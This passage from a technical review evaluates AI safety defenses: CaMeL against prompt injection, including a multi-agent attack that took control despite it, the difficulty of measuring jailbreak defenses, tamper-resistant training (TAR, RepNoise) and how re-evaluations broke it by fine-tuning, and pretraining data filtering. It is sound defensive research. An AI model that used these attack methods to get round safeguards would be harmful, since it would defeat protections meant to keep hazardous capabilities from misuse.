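The explanation above came from looking for something the survivors had in common, which can be found in any list of survivors. In the 2018 audit, two of the nine defenses survived, and both were forms of adversarial training. If survival had nothing to do with the kind of defense, the chance that those two would be the survivors is 1 in 36. That would be fairly strong evidence if someone had named the feature in advance, but it is weaker because the feature was chosen from many possible ones after the result was known.

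There are also fewer independent cases than the table suggests. The certified methods were bound to survive unless their proofs or software contained errors. TRADES and most of the RobustBench leaders derive from PGD training, so they share its strengths and any undiscovered flaws. Most of the evidence that worst-case training works without a proof therefore comes from one idea.

People's choice of which defenses to attack could also distort the comparison, since an obscure defense may look sound only because nobody has tried to break it. This bias affects the newest entries on the leaderboard, most of which have faced little besides AutoAttack, but it doesn't favour PGD training, which researchers have attacked for years and whose designers ran a public challenge to break it. RobustBench's rules against randomness and zero gradients also bias the comparison.

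The 2020 study is a better test of the explanation because it came after the audit and covered a varied enough list of defenses to test alternatives to adversarial training fairly. None of the alternatives survived. Language models provide a further test, since the explanation came from work on image classifiers.

### CaMeL, a guarantee for language-model agents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages or look things up. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

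CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection published in 2025, does not depend on the model noticing the attack. It builds on the software developer Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two language models, one trusted with tools and one that reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to a colleague:

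1. The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and emails the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the summary, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where every value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these origins against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

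The program is complete before either model receives any untrusted text. The notes can influence which of its existing branches run, but they can't add a new step. If the program sends a reminder whenever the notes mention a deadline, false notes can trigger the reminder or prevent it, but they can't make the agent delete a file. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, a computer security term for restricting a program to its intended sequences of steps.

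CaMeL's guarantee resembles a certificate in that it holds for every possible input of a stated kind. It covers a broader range of changes than an image certificate, since the attacker may write anything in the notes, with no limit on distance from the original. CaMeL can cover all these inputs because it guarantees much less about the output. It restricts only the agent's actions, whereas an image certificate fixes the answer. A false statement in the notes can still end up in the quarantined model's summary. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, an attacker can change that too, and only the security policy can block the resulting action.

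The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, as an image certificate depends on its verifier. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult even in CaMeL's restricted version of Python, because of features such as exceptions, which can redirect a program. It recommends a simpler language designed for security, in which every loop has a fixed limit.

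CaMeL makes agents somewhat worse at their tasks because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data, which is hard when the right next step depends on what a document contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL was far more secure than several lighter defenses, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. One of those defenses repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and another marks the untrusted text so the model can recognize it. Both still rely on the model to ignore planted instructions, so neither guarantees security.

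Peters-Gill and colleagues then showed that the guarantee can fail in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. They protected every agent with CaMeL and still found an attack that took control of the system. CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request, and when one agent instructs another, that request can include material the first agent had treated as untrusted. They also proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, the guarantee fails for every such system in which at least one tool returns untrusted data.

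Multi-CaMeL defends against these attacks by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The new protocol made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest. The tests ran without security policies, so the results cover attempts to control the agents' actions but not attempts to corrupt the data they pass on.

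If CaMeL had offered only a benchmark score, the 0.2% figure would have looked like almost complete security. But CaMeL defined precisely what it was supposed to prevent, so the researchers could check that guarantee, and they found a case where it didn't hold. This doesn't refute the original claim, which concerned a single agent, just as an ℓ1 attack doesn't refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes. So far CaMeL has behaved like the certified image defenses, with a real guarantee that covers less than a user might assume. However, one later study is a weak test, and CaMeL has had far less scrutiny than PGD training.

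### Why claims about language models are harder to test

Prompt injection suits a defense like CaMeL because an attack's success is often easy to define, for example by whether the agent sent an email. Most safety claims about language models are less clear. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate than robustness to small image changes, which the field has not solved after a decade.

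Attacks on image classifiers need a limit because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so researchers require the change to be small. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because developers want the model never to produce certain material, whatever the input. Any text is therefore a permitted attack, which leaves no small set of inputs for adversarial training to search or for a certificate to cover.

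Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images. An attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts in the direction of a gradient, but can change text only one word or fragment at a time. Rando and colleagues describe the available optimization methods for text as close to random search. In early 2025, people still found stronger attacks by hand than any algorithm did, though the attacks that AI agents devised in *Claudini* suggest that this gap may be closing. Better search would also help defenders, because adversarial training depends on having strong attacks to train against.

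Rando and colleagues sort existing defenses into training on known successful attacks, training against changes to the model's internal values, separate classifiers that look for harmful text, and random changes to the input. They judge that none of these produces a system whose security can be formally analysed. The first two are at least meant to reduce the harm of bad inputs. But training on known attacks resembles Mądry and colleagues' single-step training more than their PGD training, because it covers only the attacks that someone happened to find.

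Results are also hard to measure. No formula defines harmful text, so evaluators usually rely on another language model to judge it. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is harmless. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both make the same mistakes. Clean accuracy has no simple equivalent either. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, and people use language models for too many things for one test set to measure how much usefulness a defense removes. Companies also update their models without notice, so later researchers may not be able to repeat an attack on the same system.

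Rando and colleagues accept that researchers' move from toy problems to real ones may be part of the explanation. They doubt that preventing a behaviour in every context is easier than giving the right answer in each, because the same forbidden knowledge can take many forms, including a series of innocent-looking questions. They grant that newer models are probably harder to break with typical attacks, but say that most still fail against the worst ones, and that poor evaluations make progress difficult to judge. They recommend working on narrow, formal problems where researchers can measure progress, as they did with small image changes. Control-flow integrity is a good example, though it protects only an agent's actions.

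Claims that a model resists fine-tuning, or further training by an attacker, face most of these difficulties, and the attacker is stronger because they can change the model's weights as well as choose any input. In image classification, such an attacker would win trivially by training the network to give wrong answers. An evaluator has to search the space of possible weights, which Rando and colleagues say often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs. The evaluator also has many more settings to get wrong. Reproducibility is the only evaluation problem on their list that they do not attribute to these models. Once a developer has released the weights, everyone can attack the same model.

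## Tamper-resistant training of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep training it. Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but a few steps of fine-tuning can undo that. The filters and monitoring around a hosted model don't help either, because someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Any safeguard therefore has to be in the weights and keep working after an attacker changes them.

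The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It extends adversarial training from attacks on a model's inputs to attacks on its weights. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Their main aim was to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks in a way that fine-tuning could not reverse.

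### A budget of computation

Attacks on images are limited in how far they can change the image, but TAR's attacker may change any weight by any amount. Tamirisa and colleagues instead limit the attacker's computation, for example to 500 steps of fine-tuning. They assume that the attacker won't use a large fraction of the compute used to train the original model, since someone with those resources could train a model without safeguards. Their threat model covers only fine-tuning, not jailbreaks.

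Athalye and colleagues had argued that threat models should not include small limits on computing time. Some limit is unavoidable here, because with enough training an attacker can teach a model anything. But a limit is only useful if it is hard to exceed. In most of the paper's tests, 500 training steps use 32,000 short pieces of text, a tiny amount compared with the original training. An attacker who fails at 500 steps can continue to 1,000.

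### TAR's objective

TAR chooses weights θ that solve

min over θ of λ₁ · E over attacks in A [ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that an attacker ends up with after fine-tuning θ, and A is a list of simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model does badly on hazardous text. L_retain is low when the model, before any attack, still predicts ordinary text well and its internal values on that text have changed little. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part matters. The terms correspond to those of PGD adversarial training as follows:

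| | PGD adversarial training | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses | the weights θ | the weights θ |
| Attacker changes | the input, to x + δ | the weights, to attack(θ) |
| Attacker's limit in training | δ must stay in the set S | 64 steps of fine-tuning |
| Inner problem | maximum over S, approximated by PGD | average over a few chosen attacks |
| Losses | attacker raises the loss that the defender lowers | attacker and defender use different losses |
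| Performance without an attack | no separate term | L_retain |

TAR differs from adversarial training most in its inner problem. Each simulated attack is a fine-tuning run that searches for harmful weights, much as PGD searches for a harmful image, but TAR averages over the attacks, while the min-max objective takes the worst one. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attacks, combining three arrangements of training data with two learning rates (the size of each optimization step). All six used the same optimizer and batch size.

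The number of attack steps used in training also matters differently for fine-tuning than for input perturbations. PGD's projection keeps an attack inside the permitted box however long it runs, so training against seven steps at least covers the right set of inputs. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so a 500-step attack can reach weights that a 64-step attack cannot, and TAR's training does not cover those weights.

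The training works like this:

1. Apply an initial safeguard, which pushes the model's internal values on hazardous text towards random ones.
2. Pick a simulated attack and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
3. At intervals along the way, compute the gradient of L_TR on hazardous text that the attack did not use.
4. Compute the gradient of L_retain on the original, unattacked model.
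5. Add the two gradients, with their weightings, and use the sum to update the original model. Then go back to step 2.

For the weapons-related versions, Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 updates, which required about 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

Step 3 gives a gradient at the attacked weights, but step 5 has to update the original weights θ. Differentiating through the whole attack would take too much memory and time, so TAR treats the change made by the attack as a constant and applies the gradient directly to θ. BPDA makes the same kind of approximation when it ignores a step that is hard to differentiate in the backward pass.

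The approximation can be rough. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent and each step shrinks a small shift in one weight by 1%, only 53% of the shift remains after 64 steps, but TAR computes its gradient as if all of it remained. PGD training makes a similar approximation when it holds the attacked image fixed, and Danskin's theorem partly justifies this because the attacker is maximizing the defender's own loss. The theorem doesn't apply to TAR because its attacker minimizes a different loss.

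The two sides have different losses because the obvious choice for L_TR, the negative of the attacker's loss, didn't work. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply during the first few steps, but the loss then fell again and the attack succeeded. They switched to rewarding entropy, a measure of how uncertain the attacked model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). Entropy is highest when the model assigns equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at all 64 steps.

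### TAR's reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions test expert knowledge related to weapons, not instructions for making them. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam, leaving out the subjects closest to the restricted one. These are the figures in the current version of their paper:

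| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, undefended | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| WMDP, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| WMDP, TAR after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| WMDP, best earlier method after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| MMLU, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| MMLU, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The post-attack figures are averages over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The attacks ran for 500 steps and varied the data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. By these averages, TAR was far more resistant than any earlier method, but it lowered general knowledge by 10.6 points. Most of the resistance came from the attacks simulated during training. With the initial safeguard alone, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose to 61.6% after attack.

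TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks were in the training list. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions of the method, raising accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the list, the 500-step version raised accuracy to only 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. But it also suggests that a developer has to think of an attack before the attacker does. PGD training largely avoids this problem by searching the whole permitted set.

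When Tamirisa and colleagues also increased the length of the simulated attacks used in training from 8 steps to 64, the finished model resisted a 1,000-step attack for longer. More computation during training therefore seems to increase resistance, though an attacker can also run more steps.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average (61.7% in the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model (31.4% against 14.7%) and scored lower for conversational ability (6.3 against 8.1).

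### The re-evaluation

The first version of the paper had made a larger claim of resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the second version of the released biosecurity model at the original researchers' request. They first ran three of the original attacks for 1,000 steps each, with the same code and settings. They changed only the order of the training data, shuffling it differently in each of five runs.

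Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on the biosecurity questions. Those results fell within the range of the five new runs, but the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

An attacker needs only one successful run, so averaging over runs is the wrong way to summarize results, as is averaging over attacks. If an attack works 40% of the time, an evaluator who tries it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

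The same test defeated RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal values on harmful questions towards random noise. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code never shuffled the data. When Qi and colleagues shuffled it, the most harmful of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) had acknowledged that, at the same learning rate, the defense withstood three passes through the attack data with one random seed but failed after one pass with another.

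Qi and colleagues then examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that this changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. When the early steps were stable, the loss fell smoothly and the model recovered most of its accuracy every time.

This failure closely resembles the exploding gradients in the 2018 audit. TAR had made harmful weights harder for some optimizers to reach, but they could still be found. This failure also resembles the one Tamirisa and colleagues saw with their first loss, when the model resisted only the start of an attack. Replacing the loss fixed the problem for the simulated attacks, but apparently not for all real ones.

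The knowledge itself also remained in the models. Fine-tuning TAR on the text it was supposed to remember, with no hazardous material added, largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. The first released version of TAR rose from about 25% to over 45% accuracy without any fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. The second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

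They also objected to how the original paper reported its results. Of the 28 attacks, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which largely broke the defense. This common method trains a small number of added weights and needs less compute. If 26 attacks left a model at 30% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. The defense would appear to succeed, even though an attacker could choose either of the two attacks that work.

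### The reply and the smaller claim

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their paper. They traced the chat-format weakness to their ordinary training text, which mistakenly contained a lot of the hazardous material. After they cleaned the data and retrained the models, the weakness disappeared.

They attributed the effect of shuffling to a bug in their data-loading library. It ignored the random seeds they had set, so their tests used only data orders that had already appeared in training. With the bug fixed, results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run, as the re-evaluation had found. Up to 500 steps, though, the attacker's loss stayed high for nearly all attacks, whatever the data order.

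The claim therefore now covers 500 fine-tuning steps instead of 5,000. The 1,000-step attacks in the re-evaluation exceed that limit, so they don't refute the revised claim. But the revised paper still averages its results over three seeds and then over all the attacks, and it acknowledges that resistance to parameter-efficient fine-tuning varies. A claim about every fine-tuning attack of up to 500 steps would have to be based on the worst result.

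Some of the remaining resistance may also come from damage to the model. Where TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general knowledge is low too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping a tampered model useful is the attacker's problem. But honest users could also ruin the model by fine-tuning it on data that happened to include hazardous text. The model can still learn from clean data. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics raised its economics score by 5.0 points and its hazardous knowledge score by only 2.0.

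### TamperBench

Most tests of tamper resistance used different attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal values while it ran.

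For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complies.

Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the attacked model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This condition excludes attacks that make a model comply with every request but severely damage its abilities. Without this condition, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model would appear very harmful by its StrongREJECT score but might be of little practical use.

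The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model and was 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a smaller test, one attack brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83, so size didn't protect models there either.

The released TAR model did better than the other defended models, with a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But even before any attack, the defense had lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18. This 60% drop is six times the loss that the benchmark allows an attacker to cause. About 0.08 of the drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Much of the reduction in harmfulness could reflect a less capable model, since StrongREJECT also scores the quality of harmful replies.

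Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defenses themselves, on three models each, using the settings from the original papers. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four other defenses changed average harmfulness by at most 0.04 on the two models trained to follow instructions. The remaining two defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10 and still left their average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

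These tests measured refusals, for which TAR's own results had been weak, so they provide little evidence about its main use, restricting knowledge. They provide none about models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because the benchmark did not include any. For refusal safeguards, however, the evidence is strong. The search tuned the settings of existing attacks but did not design a new attack for any particular defense, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

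### A weaker attack that defenses could resist

Some of these defenses had a less demanding purpose. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses fine-tuning as a service, where customers send data to a company that trains the model for them. A customer's data might contain some harmful examples, but the company controls the training.

Booster simulates a harmful change to the weights and penalizes the model if this makes it much better at producing harmful replies. In symbols, its loss has the form

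L_align(θ) + λ · ( H(θ) − H(θ′) )

where L_align is the ordinary loss for safe behaviour, H is the loss on harmful replies and θ′ is the set of weights after the simulated change. If that change reduces H from 4 to 1, the penalty is 3λ. If it reduces H only from 4 to 3.5, the penalty is 0.5λ. The model therefore learns to give up little to a harmful update, while TAR tries to keep it bad at the harmful task after a whole series of updates.

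Hossain and colleagues tested Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned each defense against the strongest such attack they had found on the undefended model, then searched again for attacks on the defended model. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the loss in capability caused by the defenses. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before tuning and 8 points after.

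Against the full-strength version of the attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defense and model, tuned or not.

### What a narrow claim can support

The Booster result could support, for example, the claim that no fine-tuning run of at most 64 steps with at most 2% harmful data raises Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score above 0.1. This claim is as precise as one about ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, and others could try to refute it. It would be useful to companies that offer fine-tuning, because they can cap the number of steps and screen customers' data. It would also help people who fine-tune a model for an honest purpose and don't notice a few harmful examples in their data.

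The defense offers almost no protection against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because nobody can hold that person to the limits of 64 steps or 2%. The claim is useful only where the developer can enforce those limits or well-intentioned users keep to them.

Qi and colleagues recommend explicit claims of this kind and compare them to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. That delay is useful for a safe because an alarm may bring someone in that time, but nobody interrupts an attacker who is working on a downloaded model. Extra steps only increase the time and compute the attack takes, and once one person has completed it, they can share the altered weights with everyone.

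The value of such a defense depends on how many steps it withstands, and the published numbers have been unreliable. According to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by other researchers, the best defenses lasted only several hundred. TAR's claimed resistance likewise fell from 5,000 steps to 500. Without a proven limit on how fast fine-tuning can proceed, a step count is only the length of the longest attack that has failed so far. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defenses erode as training continues.

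Step counts also matter only if the attacker has to fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning does not fully measure tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal values with far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) also reports that simple attacks work against defenses of this kind.

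## Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a harmful request, but the model has usually already learned the answer in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses text from the web and elsewhere. An attacker then only has to change the model's behaviour. If the developer removes the relevant documents from the pretraining data, the model never learns the material, and the attacker has to teach it to the model.

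O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training language models from scratch with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used the biology part of WMDP as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

### The filter

The full filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out of scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected. A document passes if it contains fewer than two of the terms, as more than 90% did.
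2. A small text classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The "strong" version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training, which used more scientific text. The "weak" version adds the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

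Both versions remove a lot of harmless text because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much to avoid missing hazardous documents. With the classifier's threshold set at 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, and the classifier would have kept nearly nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist alone removed.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models given filtered data trained on some documents more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount of text. Applying both filtering stages to all the data added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed for training. It added more in machine time, occupying 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about 18% of the GPU hours of one training run. A developer can reuse the filtered data for later models.

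### What the filtered models knew

Models can guess many WMDP answers without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 biology questions from the choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also made a harder test in which the model is never shown the choices together, and its answer is the choice to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

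| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, choices shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biology, choices hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

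With the choices hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. General ability barely changed, apart from a 1.7-point drop on MMLU with the strong filter. The weak filter's gain on LAMBADA probably means little, because some extra training on multiple-choice questions moved that score by 8 to 10 points in a separate test.

The unfiltered model was weak. It answered 42.97% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, answered 64.63%. So the experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a weak model. A more capable model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the text that remains.

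### The tampering tests

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The text favoured the attacker because it included papers that the question writers had used.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, and with a variant that also trains against simulated attacks on those activations. They left out TAR because it required too much computation and was too delicate. They reported that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these baselines.

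Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Harmless training can bring back knowledge that is only hidden, as it did with TAR, so this result is the best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

Attacks on the models' internal values were surprisingly effective when the models could see the answer choices, but not when the choices were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks made the models better at guessing.

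The test was tougher than earlier ones, but by less than the number of steps suggests. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack for 10,000 steps of 16 passages each, or 160,000 passages in total. In the earlier studies they list, the largest attacks ran for 500 to 1,000 steps but used bigger batches, for a total of up to 64,000 passages. Their attack therefore used at least ten times as many steps but only 2.5 times as many passages.

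They also report the average of their four runs, so Qi and colleagues' objection to averaging applies here too.

### What the claim covers

The claim is that a 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers to WMDP questions improve little when an attacker who has its weights fine-tunes it on hazardous biology text for at most 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The claim does not cover longer training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably extract more from their models. Casper makes a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release, saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

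An attacker could easily exceed the 10,000-step budget. O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is "not a very large amount" and that a few thousand more steps would add very little to an attacker's costs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50. They also describe 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the models resist attack up to that point.

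O'Brien and colleagues reply that good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But that sum includes writing the questions, and the researchers say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract this way, so it complements filtering. No combination of the two resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers point out that someone who can find the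 right passage may not need the model much.

The filter and the test are both based on WMDP, so a dangerous topic missing from WMDP could stay in the training data without making the model look less safe. Even a perfect list of topics might not be enough. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them, including filtering and GRAM, its experimental alternative.

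Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. These models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones, and were much easier to jailbreak with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. The researchers' explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge.

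### Later experiments

AI companies also filter their pretraining data, but publish little about it. OpenAI states in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (Fortune, 2025). In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the models kept their useful abilities. The test measured what the models knew, but not how quickly an attacker could teach them what they lacked.

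Two studies of relearning used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained without the medical words and phrases did only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation.

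Fine-tuning closed these gaps far faster than one would expect from such numbers. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Models needed 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much after the removal of individual words. The advantage of document filtering was therefore much smaller than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*.

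Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison and added a method of their own. Once every 50 training steps, DETER takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that the filter removed. These are the amounts of medical text that their models with about a billion weights needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Method | Fine-tuning text needed |
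|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million tokens |

The document-filtered model caught up after seeing text equal to about 0.0005% of its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a budget of about 0.055%, over 100 times as large a share. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly. The two results are compatible because a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of a field before it learns many facts. But the difference between them shows that a claim of resistance depends heavily on the test used to decide when the attacker has succeeded.

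Catching up took 20 times as long with DETER as with filtering alone, and DETER's advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and every method in the comparison failed within the budget tested.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models with up to 3 billion weights. These models learn from amino acid sequences. The removal made them worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models, but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in GPU time for the largest model.

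In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to relearn filtered material. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting viral proteins. Neither study tested models as large as today's leading open-weight models, so there is little basis for predicting how long filtering would hold up in one.

None of this work is an outside adaptive test of *Deep Ignorance*. The later studies trained their own models instead of attacking the original ones, although EleutherAI, a research group involved in the project, has released 18 of them. The UK AI Security Institute contributed to both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, so even that replication is not fully independent.

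### Comparison with the surviving image defenses

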